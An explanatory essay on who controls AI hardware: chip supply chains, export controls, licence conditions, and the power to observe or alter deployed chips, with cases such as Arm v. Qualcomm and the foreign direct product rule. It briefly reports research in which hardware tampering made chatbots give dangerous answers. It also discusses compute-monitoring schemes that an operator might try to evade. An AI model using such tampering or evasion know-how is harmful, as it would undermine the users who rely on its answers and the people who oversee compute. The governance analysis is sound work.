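# Who controls AI hardware: chip supply chains, binding conditions, and the power to alter deployed systems

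## What is a control point in AI hardware, and what kinds of control are there?

AI hardware is the physical equipment that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. It consists of processors, memory, servers, and the cables and switches that connect the servers. The main component is the AI chip, or accelerator, a processor specialised for the arithmetic of AI models. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed to draw images on screens. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and a small number of firms in East Asia, Europe and the United States do the other work needed to produce them.

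Because so few firms are involved, a government with authority over one of them can affect AI development in other countries. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Suppliers can also use contracts, inspections and software to keep some control over chips they have sold.

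### From design to resale

Engineers design and check a chip's circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which they license from a few specialist firms. The designer then sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The leading foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. The foundry prints the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography for the finest patterns. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV machines. This process produces the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating.

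A logic die needs fast access to data, so it is paired with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which other manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. A contractor, usually TSMC again, mounts the die and the memory side by side in one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Technicians test the unit, and a server maker builds it into a machine with ordinary processors, network links, power supplies and cooling.

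The designer may sell chips directly to the firm that will run them, or through server makers and distributors. When the operator switches on the installed server, the chip starts by running its firmware, the built-in low-level software that controls its basic functions. Vendors issue new firmware from time to time to fix faults and security holes, and they use a secret number, the signing key, to mark it as genuine. After a few years, the operator may sell the machine to a buyer the original seller never vetted.

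A control point is a step, right or key whose holder can stop, condition, observe or change what others do with AI hardware. Examples are packaging (a step), a government's power to refuse an export licence (a right) and a signing key. The term was used earlier in the study of the internet. In *Control point analysis*, Clark asked which actors can directly control how the internet works, what options they really have, and how others can influence them. The last question matters for chips because the firm that holds a control point often does not decide how to use it. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, relays a report that Nvidia cut its list of approved buyers, sent out field inspectors and telephoned customers to check that their businesses were genuine. It did so after pressure from Washington.

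Control points confer three powers: denying supply, binding a user by conditions, and observing or altering a system after delivery. Public debate tends to conflate these powers, but they have different holders and work at different speeds, and a defence against one may do nothing against another.

### Denying supply

A firm that dominates a step of production can deny supply, and so can any government that can give that firm orders. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, sets three conditions for a true chokepoint: one country or a close alliance holds a near monopoly, the target cannot find substitutes in the short term, and the cutoff hurts the target far more than the country imposing it. Medical masks did not meet the second condition. In January 2020 the United States bought about three-quarters of its masks from China, and shortages followed when China curbed exports, but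 within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Rare earths are harder to replace quickly because a mine typically takes nine years to reach production.

A monopolist could also raise prices, but for chips this is the lesser worry. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration along the whole chain from minerals to AI models and argues that the danger lies in losing an input altogether. If a component makes up 2% of the cost of a server, doubling its price raises the server's cost by only 2%, but the server can't be built without the component.

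A ban on shipments can take effect the day a government issues it, but the harm builds slowly because the chips already in the target's data centres keep working. If an operator has bought the same number of chips every year and retires each one after five years, it still has four-fifths of its fleet a year after a complete cutoff. It can no longer grow, which may be the more serious loss in a fast-moving industry, but its services have not stopped. Denying factory equipment takes even longer to do harm, and the effect lasts longer. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reflects this difference. It presumes approval for chip sales among its members but not for sales of chipmaking equipment, since chips typically last a few years while a factory can produce them for many.

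Export controls are usually public. Fishman argues that a target starts adapting as soon as a control is in force, by finding workarounds and other suppliers and by investing in its own production, so he advises against tightening restrictions gradually. A country can also restrict supply less openly. The political scientist Henry Farrell writes that for years China used its control of critical minerals, or threatened to use it, only implicitly and indirectly, before it began to change how it exercised that power. When restrictions are not announced, a buyer may be unable to tell a deliberate one from an ordinary delay.

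### Binding by conditions

A supplier that does not want to refuse a sale can instead impose a covenant, or binding condition. This is a promise or restriction attached to a sale, licence or permit, such as a ban on resale or on certain users. Anyone whose consent the buyer needs can impose one, including chip sellers, software licensors and governments that grant export licences.

US rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 are a recent public example. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, exporters need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies from countries that may not buy such chips themselves. The rule is triggered by who rents the chips from the data centre, even if the chips never enter a restricted country.

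The power to set conditions is the easiest of the three for the other side to see, since a buyer can read the terms before agreeing to them. It can also be the slowest to enforce, because the supplier or regulator has to discover a violation, prove it and then impose a penalty. By then the wrong user may have had the chips for months or years. Without inspection, compliance depends on the buyer's honesty or fear of being caught. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds this gap at the centre of US export policy. The controls rely on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a shipment is diverted through a third country, and keep restricted users from renting equivalent computing power, but they don't provide the means to do any of this.

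### Observing and altering

Installed hardware can be inspected in person, and Nvidia does visit customers' sites after shipment, but much inspection is now done through software. The power to inspect depends on technical access. The vendor that writes the firmware and management tools may have that access, and so may the data centre's operator, a maintenance contractor, or an intruder who has stolen it from one of them.

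Observation and alteration require different kinds of access, and a supplier can have one without the other. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is an observation service, which Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes as giving operators a real-time view of their GPUs' operation, health and integrity. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that non-US "neoclouds", companies that mostly rent out GPU capacity to AI developers, will have to use it so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. At the time of the announcement, the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and until then customers had largely been free to decline it.

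None of that is a power to switch a chip off. A kill switch lets someone other than the operator disable a device remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way to enter or command a device without its owner's agreement. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* quotes Nvidia's assurance that its own GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Fleet Intelligence is consistent with that assurance because it does its tracking in software.

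Someone with the means to alter a deployed system can affect it as quickly as a command or update can reach it. A working remote shutdown would leave an operator no time to adjust its fleet, whereas denial leaves it years. The operator may also have no warning, because a harmful firmware change can arrive by the same route as a routine repair.

The Fleet Intelligence requirement also shows how a supplier can turn one power into another. Because Nvidia can refuse to sell, it can set a condition, and that condition obliges the customer to let itself be observed. The power to alter deployed chips would go a step further. *The Tethered Economy* (Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski, 2019) warns that in consumer goods, automated technological enforcement may replace legal process. With chips, a seller who suspects a breach of a resale ban must bring a claim, and the buyer can answer it while the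 machine keeps running. If the chip stopped by itself outside its permitted location, the buyer could dispute the decision only after losing the use of the machine.

### Weaponized interdependence

The best-known theory of this kind of power is *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019), which argues that economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs on which everyone else relies. Many scholars had expected global trade to spread power instead, because every country would come to depend on every other. Hubs form because newcomers connect to the participants that already have the most connections, a service gains value as more people use it, and firms save money by routing business through one intermediary. A state with authority over a hub can use it as a weapon, even though nobody designed it as one.

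Farrell and Newman's model case is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, when it carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. A state that can give orders to such a hub can exclude an adversary from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also read the messages that pass through and learn what its adversaries are doing, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which one observer can watch many people.

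To have either ability, a state needs a hub in its territory and the laws and agencies to compel that hub to act. The United States had the hubs and surveillance powers to watch a great deal of internet traffic, but it lacked the institutions to make its internet companies cut other countries off. Market structure also limits where the theory applies. Oil, for example, has so many sellers that no single point controls the trade.

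Chip production fits the theory well. It has hubs, most clearly in lithography and packaging, and the United States has an agency, BIS, with the legal means to use them. Farrell and Newman point to the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE. The initial US decision to exclude ZTE from global supply chains appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers, the sort of reaction Farrell and Newman expect when states use networks as weapons.

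The comparison with SWIFT works much less well after chips are delivered. A bank needs SWIFT for each new payment instruction, so exclusion disrupts its business immediately. But a chip passes through the hubs of its supply chain only while it is being made, and can then run for years without any contact with the firms that made it. A government could count chips as they leave the factories, but after that they send no data back through TSMC or ASML that it could monitor.

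This changes if something in the chip still depends on the supplier. Legal scholars call such products tethered. In the definition that Case Western Reserve University attributes to the law professor Aaron Perzanowski, tethering keeps a product connected to its seller by making its ordinary use depend on that company. The phrase "ordinary use" matters because a chip that merely benefits from updates will keep working without them, though its security holes will stay open. A chip that needed a new permission from its vendor every month would stop when the permissions stopped, leaving its owner in much the same position as a bank that relies on SWIFT. How far the theory applies to installed AI hardware therefore depends on engineering details that differ between products.

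### Why control over hardware matters

Whoever can alter computing infrastructure can threaten the people who rely on it. They could shut a system down, but one that keeps running and gives wrong results may do more damage, because its users have no reason to stop trusting it. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reports research in which tampering with the hardware beneath major AI models led chatbots to give faulty and dangerous answers. The threat can also work without anyone carrying it out. A government that believes a foreign supplier could disable its data centres has reason to be careful in a dispute with that supplier's home state, even if the belief is wrong.

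The same abilities could also let states check or enforce rules on AI. An agreement to limit the training of very powerful models would do little if the parties couldn't check each other's compliance, and chips are easier to count than software or ideas. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors would need to watch fewer than twenty factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a supervised facility. To monitor chips once they are installed, *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mechanisms that can distinguish training a new model from running a finished one (inference), so that harmless uses could continue under a ban on dangerous training. It also proposes on-site inspectors or tamper-proof cameras, because an operator with physical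 possession of a chip might otherwise modify it to escape the monitoring.

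## Who can stop an advanced AI chip from being made?

An advanced AI chip can't be finished if a single step or material is missing, so any one of several firms could halt production. TSMC could halt it fastest, since it both makes and packages nearly all the leading AI chips. If ASML refused to sell its machines, existing factories would keep running but could not expand.

Nvidia's Rubin GPU goes through all of the steps. Nvidia sells it with a companion processor, Vera, and the combination brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

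### Designing the chip

Nvidia designs Rubin itself. In the last quarter of 2025, it accounted for 77% of spending on chip components by four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon), according to the research group Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI estimates how much memory, packaging and silicon the four companies use. These estimates give a fairer idea of Nvidia's lead than a count of chips, which differ too much in size.

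AMD sells the closest equivalent to Nvidia's GPUs. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. Broadcom helps Google with its chip, the TPU, while Marvell and Alchip support the Amazon subsidiary that designs Trainium. If Nvidia stopped selling, its customers could turn to these chips, though they would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's. The rivals would also need far more factory capacity, which they would have to get from TSMC, Nvidia's own supplier.

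Arm, a Japanese-owned British company that licenses processor designs, would have trouble stopping an AI chip. It held 43% of the market for processor core designs and American firms held 52%, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which uses data from around 2021. Vera, the companion processor, runs on Arm's instruction set, but the GPU does the main calculations, and an operator can pair it with an Intel or AMD processor that needs nothing from Arm. Designers can also use RISC-V, an instruction set that is free to everyone.

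American control is much firmer in EDA software. Lin puts the American share at 96%. The main suppliers are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but operates largely from the United States. A rival tool has to model a foundry's manufacturing process accurately, so its maker needs the foundry's help. The consulting firm Deloitte expects that a region without access would have to use older processes or develop its own tools, and that either would lengthen product cycles. In 2025 Huawei reportedly had tools for 14-nanometre chips, several generations behind Rubin. (The nanometre figure names a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are newer.) But software and designs cross borders more easily than machines do, and Lin doubts that anyone can monopolise chip design for long.

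### Printing the circuits

The research group MacroPolo estimates that each of ASML's EUV machines costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. ASML itself depends on sole suppliers. Glass absorbs extreme ultraviolet light, so the machine steers it with mirrors, which Carl Zeiss makes in Germany. Trumpf, another German firm, supplies the lasers that strike droplets of molten tin to produce the light, and an ASML subsidiary in San Diego builds the light source that uses these lasers. Germany could therefore stop production of EUV machines, although it has no leading-edge chip factory.

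The nearest substitute is deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the previous generation. ASML dominates that too. In Lin's data, Nikon of Japan made 9% of immersion machines, the most capable DUV type, and ASML made the rest. A factory can print finer lines than a DUV machine normally allows by exposing the same layer several times, and the Chinese foundry SMIC reportedly made 7-nanometre chips this way. Deloitte describes the method as effective but much slower and more expensive.

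Besides lithography machines, a chip factory needs machines that repeatedly deposit thin films on the wafer (the disc of silicon), etch patterns into them and clean the surface. American firms lead in many of these. By Lin's figures, Applied Materials and Lam Research made 91% of the tools for one common deposition method and 84% of those for etching conducting layers. Japan's Tokyo Electron led in tools for etching insulating layers, with 60%. Tokyo Electron and another Japanese firm, Screen, also made 96% of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals before each exposure, so an EUV machine in Taiwan depends on Japanese equipment.

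Chinese toolmakers gained market share in etching, deposition and polishing between 2019 and 2024, but lithography remained a critical constraint for them, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*.

### Foundry, memory and packaging

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* reports, from a call with Nvidia's finance chief, that TSMC makes the silicon for both chips. TSMC's share of the foundry market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which cites the research firm TrendForce. That figure includes older chips for cars and appliances. For processes of 5 nanometres and below, which are the ones that matter for AI, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has about 90% of world capacity (range 85% to 95%).

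Samsung is the nearest substitute for TSMC, and Intel also takes orders from other designers, but neither could absorb TSMC's work soon. TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly $40.2 billion, about twelve times Samsung's foundry revenue of $3.26 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), in *2026年第二季全球前十大晶圆代工产值环比增长11.5%再创新高*. A designer also can't send the same files to another factory, because each foundry's process has its own design rules and engineers must redo much of the layout.

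Each Rubin GPU also carries eight stacks of HBM. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. All three had effectively sold out when Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) appeared in May, and Epoch expected the shortage to last through 2027. Although the three are in principle substitutes for one another, a buyer that lost one would find the other two's supply already committed.

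TSMC then joins the parts in its packaging plants, using a method it calls chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS. A thin layer of silicon wiring under the dies and memory stacks provides far more connections than an ordinary circuit board. Nearly all high-end AI chips go through this process. Intel has a comparable technique, and packaging contractors such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States can do part of the work.

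After testing, the chip goes to a server maker such as Foxconn, Quanta or Dell. Nvidia says more than 350 factories in 30 countries help produce its Vera Rubin systems, and 150 of its partners are in Taiwan. Most of these firms do work that others could take over, so the number of firms is a poor guide to who can stop the chip.

### Materials

Four Japanese companies (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm) make most of the advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which a lithography machine prints its pattern. A factory tunes its process to one resist, so switching to even a good alternative takes months of trials. In Lin's data, 53% of photomasks, the plates that hold the pattern, came from Japan and 40% from the United States.

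China's strength is earlier in the supply chain, in raw materials. It produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium and about nine-tenths of its refined rare earths. A GPU is mostly silicon and metal wiring, and neither gallium nor rare earths are main ingredients. Gallium goes into power-supply chips and optical links between servers, and rare earths go into the magnets and polishing compounds that chipmakers and their toolmakers use. A Chinese cutoff would therefore affect Rubin production indirectly, through equipment and servers. Germanium, antimony and specialty gases could also delay advanced production, according to Deloitte.

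### How fast a cutoff works and how long a replacement takes

A supplier near the end of the chain can stop shipments quickly. Epoch AI estimates that an accelerator ships about ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished and about eight weeks after its chip enters packaging. If TSMC stopped delivering wafers, Nvidia's shipments would start to dwindle after roughly ten weeks. Inventory would offset some of the loss. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of it, valued at cost, in January 2026, although not all of that was for GPUs. A supplier near the start of the chain would take longer to affect shipments. EDA firms could do little to stop Rubin, because its design is complete, but they could delay its successor.

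Replacement times are much harder to estimate, because nobody has had to replace the leader at most of these steps. The best guide is how long the leaders took. ASML delivered its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began volume production with EUV in 2019. TSMC has needed about a year for each doubling of its CoWoS capacity, even with trained staff and established suppliers. For rare earths, the best guide is Fishman's figure of nine years for a new mine. The times below are rough judgments based on these figures, and several could be wrong by a factor of two.

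| Step and leader | Nearest substitute | When a cutoff would first reduce shipments | Rough time to replace the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU design: Nvidia | AMD, Google and Amazon chips | At once | 1–3 years |
| Processor designs: Arm | Intel and AMD processors, RISC-V | With the next processor | 2–4 years |
| EDA: Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Chinese tools for older processes | With the next chip design | 5 years or more |
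| EUV machines: ASML | DUV machines with repeated exposures | When factories need new machines or parts | 10 years or more |
| Etching and deposition: Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | One another, and Chinese firms for some tools | When factories need new machines or parts | 3–10 years |
| Foundry: TSMC | Samsung, Intel | After about 10 weeks | 2–3 years for one design, longer for full volume |
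| HBM: SK Hynix | Samsung, Micron | After about 8 weeks | 2–3 years |
| Packaging: TSMC | Intel, Amkor, ASE | After about 8 weeks | 1–3 years |
| Photoresist: Japanese firms | Small producers elsewhere | When stocks run out | 3–5 years |
| Gallium: China | Recycling, metal refineries elsewhere | When stocks run out | 2–5 years |
| Rare earths: China | Mines and refineries elsewhere | When stocks run out | Up to 9 years |

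### Why the scarcest input sets output

Total cutoffs are rare. More often a supplier delivers less than its customers want, and then its power depends on how much of the other inputs those customers have.

Suppose a chip needs two logic dies, eight HBM stacks and one packaging slot, and that in one month its designer can get the following (the quantities are invented but realistic):

- 10,000 logic wafers, each with room for 60 dies, of which 70% work. That gives 420,000 good dies, enough for 210,000 chips.
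- 1,200,000 HBM stacks, enough for 150,000 chips.
- 12,000 packaging wafers with 15 slots each, enough for 180,000 chips.

If 95% of packages work, the month's output is

0.95 × min(210,000, 150,000, 180,000) = 142,500 chips.

The other 7,500 packages fail, which wastes 15,000 good dies and 60,000 memory stacks. Memory is the limit here, so if the memory makers deliver a tenth less, output falls by a tenth. The foundry could withhold up to 28% of its wafers without reducing output, and extra wafers wouldn't increase it. More memory would increase output until there was enough for 180,000 chips, at which point packaging would become the limit.

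The bottleneck has moved in this way, from packaging to memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded, and they used between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. Their share of the world's HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025. Newer chips carried more memory, and American export controls had largely closed the Chinese market to HBM makers. Advanced logic capacity was never as scarce. The four designers took only about a tenth of it in 2025 (Epoch AI has also published a figure of 12%), so they could outbid phone makers for more.

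That slack has since shrunk. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) described 3-nanometre wafers, the kind Rubin uses, as scarce by April, and found that the packaging shortage had spread to production equipment and substrates. Forecasters have disagreed about whether the packaging shortage will ease. In *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, Tom's Hardware doubted that TSMC's planned expansion to 120,000–130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 would relieve it, because cloud companies were raising their spending so fast. techsoda was more hopeful in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, citing a projection that the gap between supply and demand would narrow from about 20% to about 10% during the year.

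Scarcity also gives power to large buyers. According to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*, Nvidia secured about 650,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, roughly half of the expected output. Other designers of complex accelerators have to compete for the rest. Nvidia can keep a rival's chip from being made in quantity by booking capacity early, even though it has no authority over TSMC.

### Measuring concentration

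Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, and it runs from near zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies classify a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

In the second quarter of 2026 Samsung had 5.9% of foundry revenue and SMIC 5.4%, as Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports. 金融界 gives 3.9% for UMC of Taiwan and 3.2% for the American firm GlobalFoundries. Together with TSMC's 72.5%, these give

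72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² + 3.2² ≈ 5,346.

Smaller firms share the remaining 9.1%. None is larger than GlobalFoundries, so together they add at most 29 points to the index. An index of about 5,350 means the market is more concentrated than one split equally between two firms, which would have an index of 5,000. The index for the advanced processes alone is higher still, at least 8,100 if TSMC has 90% of that market.

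The index treats firms as independent of each other, but chip suppliers often are not. All three HBM makers, for example, buy lithography machines from ASML. If the three were equal in size, they would score 3,333, well below the foundries, and a buyer who looked only at the score might conclude that memory was the safer step. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's EUV machines to get more memory, according to Epoch AI.

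The same market shares, and therefore the same index, can carry very different risks of a total stoppage. Suppose each of the three memory makers has a 5% chance of a long stoppage in a given year. If the stoppages are independent, the chance that all three makers stop in the same year is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If all three need the same upstream supplier, and that supplier has a 5% chance of stopping them, the chance is at least one in 20.

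A high score can also exaggerate the danger, because the index doesn't measure how soon another producer could step in. Japan had 88% of the market for wafer-handling machines in Lin's data, so an index by country would exceed 7,700. But the machines are relatively simple, and the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China make them too.

### Does the United States control the chain?

American officials and commentators sometimes speak as if it did, and considerable evidence supports them. American firms design the leading AI chips, sell nearly all the EDA software and make many tools that every advanced factory needs. China is weak in the same areas. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) puts China's share at 24% of wafer fabrication and 30% of assembly and testing, but only 6% of chip design and 3% of EDA and licensed designs.

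Such figures mix up where companies are headquartered with where they produce. The Emerging Technology Observatory assigns each company's sales to the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and warns that its data are less useful for showing where production takes place. Micron counts as American in such data, but it makes much of the memory for its HBM in Taiwan and Japan. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung 2026) puts Taiwan's share of the foundry market at over 78%, which is about the Taiwanese firms' combined share of sales, wherever their plants are.

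Owning a step in production gives a country's firms the profits and the know-how. Hosting it gives the government physical access to the plant, so it can inspect the site, block shipments or, in a crisis, seize the building. A government may also have legal reach over a step that it neither owns nor hosts. The United States, for example, may have it because the producer uses American parts or software, or needs the American market.

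EUV lithography is the clearest case of legal reach. The United States does not make EUV machines, as Deloitte points out, but it influences who may buy them by coordinating export restrictions with the Dutch government. That influence has limits. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* describes ASML and the Dutch government as caught between China and America, and discusses the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would try to bring ASML's shipments under American law. The bill would have little purpose if Washington could already control those shipments as it pleased, and *The Chip Insider* suggests it may be quietly dropped.

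So whether the claim is true depends on what control means. The United States can stop almost any foreign factory from making the next generation of AI chips by withholding EDA software and several kinds of tools. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan could do the same through their own parts of the supply chain, and South Korea could severely cut output by withholding memory. None of these countries, including the United States, can make an advanced AI chip alone.

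Using the veto to stop all production at TSMC would also hurt the United States, starting with Nvidia, which earned $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue from data centres in the quarter it reported in November 2026. A general stoppage would therefore fail Fishman's test that a cutoff must hurt the target far more than the country imposing it. Denying chips to chosen customers would do the United States much less harm than halting the factories.

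### What new factories have changed

Governments in the United States, Japan and Europe have spent heavily to host more of the chip supply chain. For AI, the most important result is TSMC's factory in Arizona. It began volume production on a 4-nanometre process at the end of 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the plant's first wafer of Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin. At that point the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The US government could inspect the plant or direct its output, but it could not get finished AI chips from it without packaging capacity nearby.

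Enki AI's *AI Supply Chain Meltdown 2026* reports that TSMC announced three more factories and two advanced packaging plants in Arizona in 2025, at a cost of $100 billion, and in 2026 committed $17 billion to equip its second Japanese factory for 3-nanometre chips. SK Hynix has announced a packaging plant for AI memory in Indiana. These are plans, and chip factories often open late. TSMC's first Japanese factory, in Kumamoto, can't make a Rubin because it makes older types of chips, and the same will be true of the factory TSMC is building with European partners in Dresden.

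In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia still described its supply chain as concentrated mainly in Asia, with expansion under way in the United States and Latin America. The new plants spread the risk of an earthquake or a blockade, but they do less to reduce dependence on particular companies. A TSMC factory in Arizona uses the same ASML machines and Japanese chemicals as one in Taiwan, and TSMC's share of the foundry market has kept rising as the new factories have opened.

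## What conditions bind those who make, buy and run the chips?

Nvidia needs other companies' permission to design and make a chip, and its customers need Nvidia's permission to use the software that makes the chip useful. Governments add their own conditions when they license exports.

### Arm's licences and the Qualcomm case

Arm sells technology licences, which cover ready-made processor cores, and architecture licences, which let a company design its own cores to run Arm's instruction set. Nvidia designed Vera's cores itself, so it relies on an architecture licence. Arm keeps these agreements confidential, but a lawsuit revealed some of their terms, including a ban on transferring the licence without Arm's consent.

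In 2021 the American phone-chip company Qualcomm paid about $1.4 billion for Nuvia, a start-up designing a server processor under an Arm architecture licence. Qualcomm already had its own architecture licence, at lower royalty rates. Arm argued that Nuvia's rights could not pass to Qualcomm without Arm's consent. It terminated Nuvia's licence in 2022, then sued in Delaware for an order that Qualcomm destroy the designs Nuvia had made under that licence. In December 2024 a jury found that Qualcomm had not breached Nuvia's licence and that Qualcomm's own licence covered the processors developed from Nuvia's work. The jurors couldn't agree on whether Nuvia had breached its licence. In September 2025 the judge rejected that claim too, and Arm said it would appeal.

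The verdict did not make Arm licences transferable. Qualcomm won largely because it already held an architecture licence when it bought Nuvia. A cloud company without one would be in a much weaker position if it bought a similar start-up.

During the dispute, Arm also gave Qualcomm 60 days' notice that it would cancel Qualcomm's own licence. Qualcomm reported in early 2025 that Arm had withdrawn the notice. Phones and laptops with Qualcomm chips would have kept working even if Arm had cancelled the licence, because an Arm processor doesn't check whether its designer still has one. Arm can demand that a designer stop selling, destroy confidential material and pay damages, but if the designer refuses, Arm has to go to court.

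### Design software that expires

EDA vendors can cut off a customer without going to court, by not renewing its licence. Synopsys and Cadence mostly sell time-limited licences, commonly for two or three years. Each time an engineer opens a tool, it checks with a licence server on the customer's network. The licence file on that server has an expiry date that only the vendor can extend, and the tool won't open after that date.

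The foundry can still make a chip from the layout files it already has, but the designer can't use the expired tools to correct a fault. An unscrupulous customer might run pirated copies of the tools, but it would need current process data from the foundry.

The expiry date is also useful to governments. US export rules of December 2024 clarified that a software key falls under the same controls as the software it unlocks, even if the key only renews an existing licence (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*). If the US government restricts a tool, the vendor therefore has to let existing customers' licences run out.

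### Nvidia's software terms

A buyer owns its Nvidia GPU but only licenses the software. The licence for Nvidia's GeForce gaming card drivers forbids using them in data centres, except for blockchain processing. This keeps cloud companies from substituting cheaper gaming cards for data-centre GPUs. The restriction is purely contractual, since the drivers run just as well in a data centre.

Most AI developers program Nvidia's GPUs through its CUDA platform. The CUDA licence forbids them to reverse-engineer the output of Nvidia's tools in order to run it on another company's chips. Nvidia can end the licence if a user breaks the terms and doesn't fix the breach within 30 days, or if the user joins a lawsuit against Nvidia over the software. It can also end the licence if it decides to stop providing CUDA in a country, even if the user has complied with the terms. When the licence ends, the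 user must stop using the software and destroy all copies. An installed copy would still run, however, so to enforce this Nvidia would have to find out about the continued use and sue.

One Nvidia product does enforce its own licence. The company's virtual GPU software, which divides a GPU among several virtual machines, slows down if it can't get a licence from a server. Firms that train large models usually run their GPUs without this software.

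### Resale and service

American law gives a seller little power over second-hand machines. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), a case about toner cartridges, the Supreme Court held that a company gives up its patent rights in an item by selling it, even if the contract forbids resale or the sale takes place abroad. The seller can still sue a buyer who breaks the contract, but it has no contract with the broker who bought the machine from that buyer, or with any later buyer. In practice, its best option is to refuse to sell the first buyer more chips, which works only if that buyer wants more.

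Service contracts remain somewhat more effective after resale, because a large GPU cluster needs spare parts and firmware. Since 2014, for example, Hewlett Packard Enterprise has reserved many of its server firmware updates for customers with a valid warranty or support contract. An operator without either can keep using the machine but may struggle to repair it. Chip factories depend on their suppliers in the same way, because the manufacturer's engineers must regularly service the lithography machines.

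### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under US law

Export controls normally apply to goods that leave the country imposing them. The US foreign direct product rule extends them to goods that other countries make with American technology. The rule has several versions, each combining a list of products with a list of destinations, uses or users (Holland & Knight, 2024). A product comes under US law if it is on the first list and its destination, use or user is on the second.

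Suppose a company in Singapore designs an AI chip with its own engineers, without American software or parts, and hires TSMC to make it in Taiwan. TSMC's lawyers would have to work through four steps.

1. **The type of chip.** BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The main control starts at a TPP of 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), with a lower threshold of 1,600 for chips that pack their performance densely. If the Singaporean chip performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, its TPP is 750 × 8 = 6,000, so the control covers it.
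2. **The tools.** A chip counts as a direct product of American technology if an essential machine in the factory is itself a product of controlled American technology. TSMC's factories use etching and deposition machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research. One such machine is enough, however little it adds to the cost of the chip.
3. **The destination.** The version for advanced computing chips applies worldwide. The Biden administration widened it in January 2025, and BIS kept that scope when it repealed most of the surrounding regulation in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. The chip is now "subject to" US export regulations, although it has never been near the United States.
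4. **The licence.** Being subject to the regulations doesn't always mean that a shipment needs a licence. Shipping this chip to China does. So does shipping it to Singapore, one of five countries that BIS added in November 2026. A shipment to a German company for its own use would generally not need one.

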